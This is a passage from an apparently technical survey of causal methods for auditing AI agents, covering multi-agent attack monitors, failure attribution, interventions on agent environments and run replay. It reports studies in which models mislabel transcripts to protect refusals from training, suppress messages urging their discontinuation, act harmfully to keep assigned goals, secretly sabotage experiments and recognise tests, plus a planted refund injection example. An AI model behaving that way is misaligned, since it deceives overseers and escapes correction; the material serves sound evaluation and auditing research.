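Partial randomization would not fully remove the bias in the credentials example either. At σ = 0.5, when a fair coin decides half of the choices about reading the file, uploads occur in 33% of runs with a read and 12% of runs without. The gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to 20, but it should be zero. If the log marks the randomized choices, the auditor can get the right answer by using only those runs.

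### A graph of features inside a model

In *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used J-PCMCI+, a version of the PCMCI+ algorithm that combines datasets collected under different conditions. They measured twelve features corresponding to symptoms of depression and mania, such as guilt and grandiosity, from the model's activations while it wrote. A black-box auditor could not repeat this without access to the activations, but the design shows how much control the method needs.

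A model answered the same 30 questions in each of 50 rounds. When answering a question, it saw only its answers to the other 29 from the previous round, so it could not copy its earlier answer to the same question, and one answer could influence another only with a delay of exactly one round. For the first 25 rounds, the researchers increased one feature by adding to the model's activations, and repeated this for each feature. They ran every condition ten times, which gave 120 sequences per model, and fitted the graph to the first 25 rounds. They then refitted it to 1,000 resampled datasets and removed any link that appeared in fewer than 70% of them.

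In the 32-billion-parameter model that the researchers mainly report, the graph had two clusters, one of depression features and one of mania features, with many links within each and few between them. The direct experiment was consistent with this graph. When the researchers pushed one feature up, others rose too, mostly in the same cluster, and many stayed high after the pushing stopped.

The interventions give good evidence that these features influence one another. They do not test individual arrows, because the experiment measures total effects and each arrow represents a direct effect. The same steered runs were also used to fit the graph, so they are not an independent check on it. The strength given for each arrow comes from the fitted equations. Lee and colleagues call the assumption of no hidden common causes strong and often difficult to justify.

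### Attacks that spread between agents

Transfer entropy has a more practical use in systems where several agents work together and an attack on one can spread to the rest. Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, built a monitor that estimates, at every turn, how much each agent influences every other through messages, shared memory, tools and runtime behaviour such as delays and errors. The influence of agent i on agent j through channel c is a conditional form of transfer entropy:

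aᵢⱼ(t) = I(u; v | h)

Here u is what agent i is doing in that channel, v is agent j's behaviour in the same turn, and h is a running average of agent j's earlier behaviour. I is the mutual information between u and v once h is known, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In practice the monitor predicts v from h and measures how strongly the prediction error depends on u. It raises an alarm when total influence grows, the separate routes along which it spreads become more entangled, and further checks confirm the pattern.

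Venkatesh and colleagues tested the monitor on 2,908 runs of four multi-agent frameworks, with attacks in about three quarters of the test scenarios. On the AutoGen framework, with the false alarm rate set at 5%, the monitor caught 87% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best competing detector that worked during the run and 71% for a language model that read the whole record afterwards. Across all the frameworks, the monitor caught 79% of attacks when it conditioned on the target's history and 60% when it measured plain mutual information without that history.

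The monitor also assigns three roles to agents. The origin is the agent with the most outgoing influence when the alarm begins, the amplifier has the most outgoing influence relative to incoming influence, and the bridge has the highest product of the two. The monitor identified the origin correctly in 73% to 86% of successful attacks, depending on the benchmark and framework, but identified all three roles correctly in only 33% to 51%.

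The result for the attack's origin is the best supported, because the benchmark's designers planted the attack and so knew where it started. The labels for the other roles come from the logs. For instance, the correct amplifier is the agent whose corrupted outputs were reused by the most other agents. Nobody removed that agent to see whether the attack would have stopped. Venkatesh and colleagues acknowledge this and say they use "causal influence" to mean predictive dependence.

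Their formula accounts for the target's own history but not for what third agents are doing. If a manager sends the same poisoned task to two workers who also exchange messages, one worker may appear to influence the other when both are actually following the manager.

### Diagnosing ordinary failures

*Agentic AI Process Observability* (Fournier, Limonad and David, 2025) applies causal discovery to the times at which agents call their tools. The test system was a toy calculator with one agent to break an expression into parts, one to calculate and a manager that was supposed only to delegate. It was run 290 times on the same expression, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. The resulting graph shows which calls depend on which others and where runs take different paths.

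The most useful finding was that the manager agent did arithmetic itself in most runs, against its instructions. The log records which agent made each call, so this finding does not depend on the causal model. The model's arrows between calls are less certain because they come from the timing of calls in unaltered runs.

Fournier and colleagues also give two rules for how many runs such an analysis needs. Estimating how often runs take a given branch requires n = Z²p(1 − p)/E² runs, where p is the branch's share, E the acceptable error and Z a constant for the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). If half the runs take a branch, keeping the error within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 385 runs. To be 95% confident of seeing a rare branch at least once, the auditor needs enough runs that (1 − p)ⁿ is below 0.05, which is 299 runs for a branch that occurs 1% of the time. Meeting these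 sample sizes helps the auditor estimate branch frequencies but doesn't establish whether one call causes another.

In *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to identify the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. They rank the agents by combining a causal graph with Shapley values. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the group's result over all the orders in which the agents could join. They use a simulation to estimate how much the result would have improved if the agent had performed normally, and multiply the Shapley value by that estimate. In a second procedure, they fit a graph to features of the individual steps and rank the steps by their estimated effect.

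Ma and colleagues say that performance effects run opposite to the flow of data, and their definition reverses every arrow in the data-flow graph. This reversal is hard to follow because in their own example, one agent causes a second agent to fail by passing it bad data, so the effect runs in the same direction as the data.

On Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs with human labels, the method picked the labelled step in 36% of the automatically generated cases and 18% of the hand-built ones. The best simpler method, which asks a language model to read the log, reached 26% and 7%. The causal method was worse than the best simpler method at naming the responsible agent in the automatically generated cases (48.5% against 54.3%) and only slightly better in the hand-built ones. These figures measure agreement with human annotators, who may not have found the actual cause.

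Ma and colleagues did carry out one test by intervention. For each of 50 failed runs, they gave the diagnosis to a language model, had it rewrite the step diagnosed as faulty, and reran the task from there. The success rate was 37.8%, compared with 18.3% after a random change and 15.4% without a repair. The diagnoses clearly helped, but this may have been because they identified the right step or because they described a good repair, as in one example where a vague search became a specific one. The comparison with a random change does not distinguish between these explanations, but giving the model an equally detailed diagnosis of a different step would have.

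The weaknesses of a fitted model affect two other methods more directly. *CausalTrace* (2026) computes counterfactuals from a fitted graph, so any false arrow in the graph carries over into them. TRACE tests for independence with a sequence model, which may suit long and varied logs better than a simple statistical test. But in the credentials example, even a sequence model that predicted perfectly would show that reads predict uploads.

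### Other ways a fitted graph can be wrong

If two agents act in the same step, time order no longer shows the direction of causation between them. PCMCI+ can sometimes recover the direction from the variables around the pair, and otherwise it leaves the link undirected. Déletang and colleagues had to intervene to tell a leader from its imitator. Logging can make the problem worse, for example when an agent makes several tool calls at once and the log lists them in the order they finished. Venkatesh and colleagues instead take the direction from the record of who sent what to whom.

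Causal discovery algorithms such as PCMCI+ look for causes at fixed delays, but a language model can react to anything still in its context. An instruction planted at step 3 may take effect at step 7 in one run and at step 40 in another, so no single delay shows a strong association. Runge found that allowing delays longer than necessary does little harm to PCMCI+, but this does not help when the delay varies from run to run. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by showing the model only its previous round of answers, which an auditor of a deployed agent cannot do.

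An agent may respond to the same event differently as a run goes on. Suppose an error raises the chance of a retry from 20% to 60% in the first half of a run, but lowers it from 60% to 20% in the second half, when the agent has begun to give up. If errors are equally common in both halves and the auditor pools all steps, the retry rate is 40% with or without an error, so the pooled data show no link. Ma and colleagues try to handle such changes by summarizing the task, the configuration and the state of the run in a learned variable and conditioning on it. Removing that variable lowered their accuracy at finding the labelled step from 36% to 22%. This suggests that the variable carries useful information, but it doesn't show that the variable captures every change that matters.

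An algorithm that infers causes from logs can miss a real cause when the agent almost always responds to an event in the same way. Suppose the refund agent requests approval after every fraud warning and at no other time, and that only the request affects harm. Every run with a warning also has a request, so among those runs the request can't help predict harm, and the algorithm may drop the link between request and harm. Every run with a request also has a warning, so the algorithm may drop the link between warning and harm too. The graph would then show harm with no cause. If the agent occasionally departs from this pattern, the result depends on those few runs, which may be unusual in other ways.

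An auditor has to pool many runs, and therefore rely on the stability assumption, because each run is short and may contain a harmful action only once. Runge's simulated example has 500 time steps, while the hand-built failures in Who&When have between 5 and 130. Testing many possible links also produces false ones. With 20 columns and delays of up to 10 steps, there are 4,000 possible links between steps, and at a significance level of 0.01 about 40 of them would pass the first round of tests even if none were real. Resampling, as Lee and colleagues do it, removes many of these false links, but it would not remove the arrow from the credentials file to the upload, because that arrow would appear in nearly every resampled dataset.

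## Experiments that change the agent's environment

In the credentials example, an auditor who controls the agent's environment can determine whether reading the file causes uploads without knowing about the hidden plan. Before each run, the auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to show the agent the file's contents or block access to it. The plan then cannot influence which runs include the file, so the upload rate is about the same in both groups, and the auditor can conclude that reading the file does not cause uploads. The coin toss also prevents confounding by other factors, including those nobody has thought of.

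### Small agents in grid worlds

The grid-world agents that Déletang and colleagues studied were small neural networks that had learned by trial and error to collect rewards. They are far simpler than current agents, which makes it easy to see what an intervention reveals and a log doesn't. Each experiment follows four steps:

1. Put the trained agent in a test environment, watch it and try out some changes, in order to settle on a question.
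2. Draw a causal graph with a few variables, such as "the reward is on the left" and "the agent goes left".
3. Estimate the probabilities in the graph from many simulated runs, typically 1,000. If an intervention creates a situation that the agent would never reach by itself, such as lava appearing next to it, the branch that starts there needs its own runs, because the ordinary ones contain no information about it.
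4. Use the model to answer the question, then check the answer by making the same change in the simulator.

In the first experiment, an agent walks through a T-shaped maze with a reward at one end of the crossbar. The floor is either grass or sand, and in the ordinary mazes each type of floor always appears with the reward on the same side. The researchers trained agent A only on the ordinary mazes and agent B on all four combinations of floor and side.

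| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the reward is on the left, in ordinary mazes | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Goes left when the researchers place the reward on the left | 53.6% | 99.6% |
| Goes to the side that matches the floor, when the researchers set the floor | 98.7–99.6% | 49.7–51.5% |

Agent A was following the floor. It still found the reward about half the time after the intervention, because the floor still matched the reward in about half of the mazes. A log of ordinary mazes could not have revealed this, however long it was, because floor and reward never come apart in it. This is a violation of positivity, and the researchers fixed it by creating the missing combinations. (Their text and their table disagree about which floor goes with which side, but this does not affect the result.)

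The second experiment tests memory. A tile at the start of a wide corridor indicates which end of the maze holds the reward, and the agents can see only one tile around them. One agent has an internal memory and the other has none, yet both go to the correct end in at least 97% of ordinary runs. Déletang and colleagues suspected that the agent without memory kept to the wall on the correct side, so that its position stored the information. Near the end of the corridor, they pushed each agent to the opposite wall. The agent with memory still reached the correct end in 99.6% of runs. The agent without memory did so in 10.7% of runs after one type of tile and 0.4% after the other. If a language-model agent keeps notes in a file, an auditor could apply the same test by changing the file halfway through a run.

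In the third, a red agent and a blue agent simultaneously step left or right. One leads by choosing at random, and the other copies it, apart from occasional random moves. The two usually move together whichever one leads, so observation leaves the probability that blue leads at exactly 50%. The researchers then forced red to go left. Blue should usually go left too if red leads, but only half the time if blue leads. When blue went left, the probability that blue leads fell to 36%, and when blue went right, it rose to 82%. These figures correspond to an imitator that matches its leader about 90% of the time, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.36. A single intervention leaves considerable doubt, but if blue followed red in five interventions out of five, the probability that red leads would be about 95%.

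Researchers ran two other similar experiments. In one, they moved a reward around a room. The agent collected it in 99% of runs when the reward was in the south, where it had always been in training, but in only 23% when it was in the north. In the other, they tested another agent in a room with a key and a door that was sometimes closed. In ordinary runs, this agent succeeded equally often with and without the key, because it skipped the key only when the door was already open, which hid the key's effect. When the researchers controlled whether the agent had the key, it succeeded in 98% of runs with the key and 50% without.

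The remaining experiment asks about a single run that nobody can repeat. An unknown agent collected a red reward when one of two gates was open, and the question is whether it would have chosen red if the other gate had been open. The estimated probability is 99%, but only because the researchers assumed that the agent belonged to one of two types, one that prefers red and one that prefers green, and trained an example of each to see how it behaves. They admit that without such a reference population no meaningful counterfactual claim about a single agent is possible. (An auditor who can replay the recorded run has another option.)

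### Letting an algorithm choose the experiments

The DeepMind researchers chose every intervention themselves, and they say that finding the right hypotheses and experiments takes ingenuity and a lot of labour. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) automates the choice of experiments for the narrower question of what each of an agent's actions requires and changes. The user supplies a vocabulary of facts about the world, and the agent supplies a list of its actions. The algorithm picks a starting state and a sequence of actions, has the agent carry them out in a simulator, and uses the result to choose the next test.

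One example is a robot that drives a truck from one place to another. The vocabulary has four relevant facts: the truck is at the starting place, the truck is at the destination, the starting place is blue, and the destination is blue. Each fact may or may not be necessary for driving, and driving may make it true, make it false or leave it unchanged, which allows 2⁴ × 3⁴ = 1,296 possible models. Suppose the algorithm first puts the robot in a state where only the first fact is true, and the robot drives successfully. None of the other three facts can be necessary, so this run reduces the 16 possible sets of requirements to two. A second run with the truck somewhere else shows which of the two is correct. An algorithm that learned from a log in which every starting place was blue might conclude that the colour mattered.

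Verma and Srivastava show that this method recovers a correct causal model if the agent's world is deterministic, fully observable and unchanging. A language-model agent usually violates all three conditions. The learned model also covers only what the agent can do and what happens as a result. For the refund agent, it would include the refund tool's need for an order number, but not the reason the agent decided to use the tool.

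### Changing what an action leads to

An auditor can test whether an agent acts for the sake of some result by changing which action produces that result. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of agency on this test. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. This excludes a rolling ball, which has no policy that could adapt. In the paper's main example, a mouse steps left or right on an icy floor to reach some cheese. The causal graph has variables for the step, the mouse's position and the cheese, and each of these has a "mechanism" variable that determines how it responds to its causes. One mechanism variable represents how slippery the ice is, and another represents the mouse's policy, meaning its rule for choosing steps. If someone changes the ice so that a step to the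 left carries the mouse to the right, and the mouse's policy then reverses as well, its steps depend on where they lead.

The test can miss a goal if the agent can't learn about the change. A mouse that doesn't know about the new ice will keep stepping the old way, even if it wants the cheese very much. The auditor therefore has to tell the agent about the new consequences, let it discover them, or retrain it.

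*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes an experiment of this kind on recent language models. Each model read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, for example because the work supported mass surveillance. The tested model had to label each transcript as compliant or non-compliant with the instruction, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". In the standard version, the prompt said that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would become negative training examples, which would discourage future models from refusing. In the reversed version, it said that transcripts labelled "compliant" would become negative examples instead. The transcripts and the labelling rule were the same in both versions.

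Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls in the standard version and 3.3% in the reversed version. For Claude Mythos Preview, the figures were 85.6% and 16.7%. The two versions differed only in the stated consequence, so it must have caused most of the wrong labels. It did not cause all of them, because Mythos Preview still chose the wrong label in 27.8% of calls when the prompt left the consequence out. In the outputs the researchers inspected from that version, the models usually reinterpreted the refusal as compliance with some higher instruction.

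The effect is large, but it comes from only 18 transcripts, which the researchers chose because Claude models often treat the issues in them as morally important. In the standard version, GPT-5.5 mislabelled 11.1% of calls and Gemini 3.1 Pro mislabelled 1.1%. These lower rates don't show that the two models are generally unaffected by consequences, because the researchers did not search as thoroughly for issues that those models might treat as important.

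### Randomizing many features at once

To compare several possible causes, an experimenter can vary them all independently. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, did this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, with 12 features of simulated office environments. Six of them should matter to an agent that pursues a goal strategically:

- whether the prompt gives the agent a goal
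- whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want
- whether the humans threaten to replace or restrict the agent
- whether someone will review its actions
- whether misbehaviour would achieve anything
- whether its reasoning is private

The other six include instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour or to act independently, the amount of irrelevant material, and the date.

The 11 environments gave models a chance to do something the humans would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the AI, or marking a security alert as spam. For each run, the researchers drew each feature's value independently at random, so no feature could confound another's effect. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models, and a language model judged that 21% of the runs contained the unsanctioned behaviour.

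They analysed the results with a logistic regression:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here p is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, b is a baseline for the particular model and environment, and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the contribution of feature i at its current value. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so a feature that adds 0.69 doubles the odds. Changes from 1% to 2% and from 33% to 50% both roughly double the odds. This scale is useful because rates of unsanctioned behaviour vary so much. In one email scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 misbehaved in 6% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 89%.

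The largest effects came from giving the agent a goal, creating a conflict with the humans' goals, telling it not to take unwanted actions, and telling it how independently to act. Adding a goal or a conflict increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect on a model in an environment. The strategic features accounted for slightly more than half of what all 12 features explained, and this share was between 30% and 70% for most models. More capable models were more sensitive to goal conflicts, though this varied a lot between models.

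Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as some evidence that consequences do not strongly drive the behaviour, which seems to conflict with the labelling experiment. But Lynch and colleagues stated the consequence in one sentence, whereas Järviniemi and colleagues often left the model to infer it, for example from a calendar entry showing that the user would meet the recipient of an unsent email later that day. They say they don't know whether the models understood these cues. The experiments also used different models and tasks, so they do not show how much consequences matter in general.

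Identifying the feature that changed the behaviour does not establish the agent's motive. The conflict effect was especially large for the Claude 4.5 models in an environment where the user asks the agent to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. These models almost always sent the email when there was no conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first, which counted as unsanctioned because the decision could not wait. The conflict caused the delay, but the researchers think the models may simply have been cautious.

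### What the experimenter can get wrong

An intervention can test only a variable that somebody has thought of. In the grass-and-sand maze, moving the reward shows that agent A is not following it, but not what the agent follows instead. Déletang and colleagues could see the floor on the screen, so they could test it. A language-model agent may read thousands of words before it acts, and any phrase in them could be what it follows. Järviniemi and colleagues took their 12 features from earlier work. In the few cases where they checked, a regression with additional features specific to each environment still captured only about half of the variation that the settings could explain.

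An edit may also change more than the experimenter intended. Järviniemi and colleagues created a goal conflict by adding several long messages about a change in company strategy, but they often indicated human review in a single sentence. If the conflict has a larger effect, this difference in emphasis may be part of the reason. In the labelling experiment, the standard sentence changes the consequence and may also make the prompt look manipulative, as Opus 4.7 wrote in one of its reasoning transcripts. Another version could separate these effects by keeping the consequence but explaining it in a way that gives the model no reason to suspect manipulation.

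Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, measured how much presentation alone can change how often a model acts harmfully. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a fairly old open model, 94 conflicts in which it could preserve its assigned goal only by doing something harmful. They presented each conflict in three simulated mailboxes, with 1,880 runs per mailbox. When the prompt said that the harmful action was the only way to preserve the goal, the model took it in 45.3% of runs. The rate fell to 25.4% when the model had to work this out from open messages, and to 2.8% when it also had to find the messages.

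In 84% of the runs behind the last figure, the model neither took the harmful action nor refused, so the figure doesn't show that the model behaves well in realistic conditions. In the other 16%, the model reached a decision, and about one in six of those decisions was harmful (2.8 / 16). An auditor who makes an environment more complicated and sees less harm therefore has to check whether the agent refused or never reached the decision. A more capable model might find the messages and reach the decision more often.

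Selection can also create an apparent effect. Suppose that researchers look for misbehaviour in a scenario where the agent faces replacement, and keep adjusting the details until they find some. They then remove the threat, and the misbehaviour becomes rarer. This would probably happen even if the threat had no effect, because they tuned every other detail to produce misbehaviour in the version with the threat. Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis. To reduce it, they tested each adjustment on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models. An auditor investigating an incident has a similar problem, since the incident came to light because something went wrong. A fair test compares the edited environment with fresh runs of the original, some of which may end harmlessly, rather than with the incident itself.

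### Agents that recognize a test

We can learn about an agent's ordinary behaviour from an experiment only if the agent acts in the test as it would in deployment. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. They showed each model transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real uses, and asked it up to five questions about where each transcript came from. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test receives a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real use; guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest. The study does not include Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5.

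These scores show what models can recognize when asked, which may be more than they recognize while working on a task. The scores also depend on which model took part in the conversation, which accounted for 11% of their variation. Every model rated real conversations with Claude as less test-like than those with GPT or Gemini models. Li and colleagues partly correct for this confounder.

Another measure is how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it might be in a test. Lynch and colleagues counted such remarks in a simulated AI lab where the agent disagrees with an experiment it is supposed to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro made such remarks in 12 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 5 of 20, and models from other developers in at most 2 of 20. These counts are lower bounds on how often the models recognized a test, because a model can recognize one without mentioning it.

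It is less clear how much recognising a test changes behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a test and in 4 of the other 8, but 20 runs are too few to show a difference. In Anthropic's 2025 *agentic misalignment* study, Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test than when it said the situation was real. This is only an association, since whatever made the scenario seem artificial in some runs could also have changed the behaviour directly.

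Some experiments have intervened on the belief itself. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers, then repeated the task with a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the bias. The paper argues that the original bias is therefore unlikely to come from unspoken recognition of the test, because a model that already knew it was in a test would not have reacted to the note. That rules out full recognition, but a model that merely suspected a test could still have reacted. The note also said that the prompt was "designed to test your behavior", which may itself encourage care. Other studies changed what the model writes in its reasoning. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing remarks about being tested changed the rate of covert actions in one of them,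 but had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models in another. (Researchers with access to activations can also intervene on a model's internal representation of being tested.)

A randomized comparison can still be valid when the agent recognizes the test. If an edit leaves the agent's suspicion unchanged, the difference between the two groups is a real effect of the edit, though possibly only on an agent that suspects a test. If the edit makes the agent suspicious, suspicion is a mediator, and part of the measured effect may disappear in deployment. Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of this in the Claude 4.5 models, where features such as a goal conflict changed the odds of an unprompted remark about being tested by a factor of up to about two. An auditor can check for this by counting such remarks in each group, but the count misses any suspicion the model does not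 express. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

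## Replaying a run to find the step that caused the harm

Experiments on the environment show what influences an agent on average. After an incident, though, the auditor usually has one bad run, often dozens of steps long, and wants to know which step made it go wrong. The auditor can read the log and judge, or replay the run from a chosen step with that step resampled or changed. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026), a survey that covers ways of measuring what each part of a run contributes, ranks replay as the strongest evidence. Reading the log can show that a later step used an earlier one, but not that the outcome depended on the earlier step.

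### How well readers find the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the standard test for log readers, which Ma and colleagues also used. It contains 184 failed runs in which teams of language-model agents tried to answer real-world questions. An algorithm assembled the team in 126 of the runs, which have at most 10 steps each. The other 58 come from one hand-built team and are much longer on average.

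The task in the benchmark is to find each run's "decisive error". A mistaken action is decisive if the run would succeed after that action was replaced with a correct one, with everything before it unchanged and the later actions adjusted "to ensure correctness". If a run has several such mistakes, the earliest one counts. Although this definition is counterfactual, three experts labelled the runs without rerunning them. They spent 84 hours reading the logs and checking the websites that the agents had visited. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

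Read literally, the definition is also very broad. If the annotator may correct all the later actions too, then fixing almost any early mistake would rescue the run, even a mistake that did no damage. In practice the annotators looked for the most severe mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues admit that severity can be subjective. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the decisive step from the origin, which is the earliest step where the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. Two careful readers could therefore correctly name different steps.

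Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the labelled steps. Their best method, which showed GPT-4o the log one step at a time, found the right step in 14.2% of cases, compared with 11.6% for random guessing. Both figures are averages over the two kinds of team and over trials with and without the correct answer to the question. On the longest runs, accuracy fell to almost zero. Naming the responsible agent is much easier. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a GPT-4o judge named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-built team's failures but the right step in only 6.9%.

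The state-of-the-art figure of about 14% that Shah and *CausalFlow* both cite is out of date. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports 55.2% on the short runs and 29.3% on the long ones with Claude Opus 5, or about 47% overall. Much of the progress comes from better models. Reading only the raw log, without the correct answer, Opus 5 found the labelled step in 46.4% of the short runs, compared with 13.5% for GPT-4o.

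As of October 2026, the best result on the whole benchmark appears to be the 52.7% reported in *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The method uses a language model to link each step to the earlier content it relies on, flag steps that may break the task's requirements, and trace where each flagged step's error came from and where it spread. In one run, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, another agent left out *Demon Slayer* when comparing two rankings at step 16, and the team answered "five" instead of "six" at step 19. The method correctly picked step 16. At the end of its analysis, the model also judges whether correcting each flagged step would have saved the run, but this is a guess, because nobody replays the run with the correction.

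### Failures without a decisive step

These scores measure agreement with annotators, but some failures have no decisive step to agree on. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) looked for decisive steps by replaying failed runs from a simulated airline and shop, where success depends on the final state of a database. In each run, they searched for the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right final state. Only 66 of 596 failures by Llama 3.1 8B, a small and rather old model, had such a change. In most of the others, the agent had stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible.

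For those runs, the step where the agent gave up is labelled by convention. As a result, a rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, is right 67% to 96% of the time on three of their test sets. On failures with a step that replay can confirm, the rule does little better than chance. The share of failures with such a step ranges from 2% in the shop with Llama to 87% in a telecom simulation with GPT-4.1. Positional rules are much weaker on Who&When. Always naming the first step scores 16% on the short runs and always naming the last scores 12% on the long ones, so the best current methods clearly gain some accuracy from reading the content.

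Another way to get trustworthy labels is to cause the failures. Who&When Pro, as *ReCast* (2026) describes it, contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by putting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. Deng and colleagues' method found the step with the planted error in 80.3% of 300 such runs. With the same model, reading the whole log at once scored 69.7% on these runs, compared with 17.9% on the original benchmark. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and they guarantee that each run has one decisive step, which natural failures do not.

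### Resampling a step and running forward

Causal Agent Replay, Shah's method, doesn't ask anyone to judge what would have happened. It works as follows:

1. Restore the exact context from which the agent chose its action at step k, keeping all earlier steps as recorded.
2. Have the same model choose its action again.
3. Let the run continue to the end, with the agent making every later choice afresh.
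4. Do this K times and calculate the share of runs that end in harm, with a confidence interval.
5. Subtract this share from the recorded outcome (1 for harm) to get the step's effect, again with an interval.
6. Repeat for every step.

If 6 of 20 reruns end in harm, for example, the share is 30% (95% interval 15% to 52%) and the estimated effect is 0.70. The software can also force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the history, or switch to another model from step k on. All of this assumes that the restored run behaves like the original.

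Step 3 creates a problem. Suppose the refund agent, given the planted note, decides to issue a refund in 30% of fresh attempts and always carries out its decision.

| Step redrawn | Runs that end in a refund | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 30% | 0.70 |
| Decide | 30% | 0.70 |
| Call the refund tool | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The lookup seems to matter as much as the decision, although the agent looks up the same order in the same way every time. Redrawing the lookup has an effect only because the agent then makes its decision again. The size of the effect therefore can't identify the cause. Shah instead picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, and calls it the point of commitment. After that step, redrawing a step no longer prevents the harm. In this example, the rule correctly selects the decision.

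However, the step that the rule selects depends on the number of reruns. Suppose the agent backs out at the tool call 2% of the time. With 20 reruns, the auditor will probably see no clear effect there and will select the decision. With 500, about ten reruns will end without a refund, the interval will exclude zero, and the rule will select the tool call, which is the answer Shah set out to avoid. An auditor who uses the rule should therefore also set a minimum effect size.

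Subtracting the next step's effect from a step's effect is more informative, and it uses the same numbers. The difference shows how much the risk of harm rose once the step had turned out as recorded. In the table, it is 0 for the lookup, 0.70 for the decision and 0 for the rest. If the agent sometimes backs out at the tool call, the call is assigned 0.02 instead of all the blame. The differences are noisier than the effects because each combines two estimates.

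### When harm needs two mistakes

Now suppose the shop pays a fraudulent claim only if the agent skips the photo and later skips the manager's approval. In the recorded run, the agent skipped both. Whenever the agent makes either choice again, it skips that step with probability 0.3, independently of the other choice.

Redrawing the photo step also redraws the approval step, so harm follows in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of reruns, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the approval step leaves the photo skipped, so harm follows in 30% of reruns, an effect of 0.70. The two effects sum to 1.61, although redrawing everything lowers the risk by only 0.91. The latest-step rule selects only the approval step, even though skipping the photo was just as necessary for the harm.

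Shah uses Shapley values for such cases. A step joins the group when the auditor holds it at its recorded action, and the agent resamples all steps outside the group.

| Steps held as recorded | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| Photo skipped | 0.30 |
| Approval skipped | 0.30 |
| Both skipped | 1.00 |

If the photo step joins first, it adds 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21, and the approval step then adds 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70. In the opposite order, the two amounts change places. Each step therefore averages (0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455, and together they account for exactly 0.91. (The subtraction described above gives 0.21 and 0.70, because it uses only the order in which the steps happened.)

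With more steps, there are too many orders to try, so Shah's estimator samples some at random and pairs each with its reverse. On a simulated system of this kind, it gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step about zero, with a total of 0.909. The estimator evidently computes what it should, but Shah built the simulated system and so knew its structure. Apart from a demonstration on the refund attack, he has not tested the method on failures of real agents, so nobody knows how often it finds the right step in those failures.

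Shapley values also assign blame to a step that merely carries out an earlier decision, an error that the latest-step rule avoids. In the refund case, the agent always carries out its decision. Holding only the decision as recorded leads to a refund every time, but so does holding only the tool call, because the call pays the money whatever the agent decided. By Shah's definition, the decision and the call then get 0.35 each. The call gets half of the blame because the calculation includes runs in which the agent decides against a refund and then issues one anyway.

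### Substituting a better step

*CausalFlow* replaces a step with a correction instead of resampling it. For each step, a language model sees the earlier context, the step itself and feedback on the failure, and proposes three lightly edited versions. The method tries each of them and works out how the rest of the run would have gone. The step's responsibility score is

CRS(s) = 1 if at least one corrected version leads to success, and 0 otherwise.

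The method keeps the smallest edit that made the run succeed, among those it tried, as the repair. In tests on arithmetic, programming, web search and medical browsing, it repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%).

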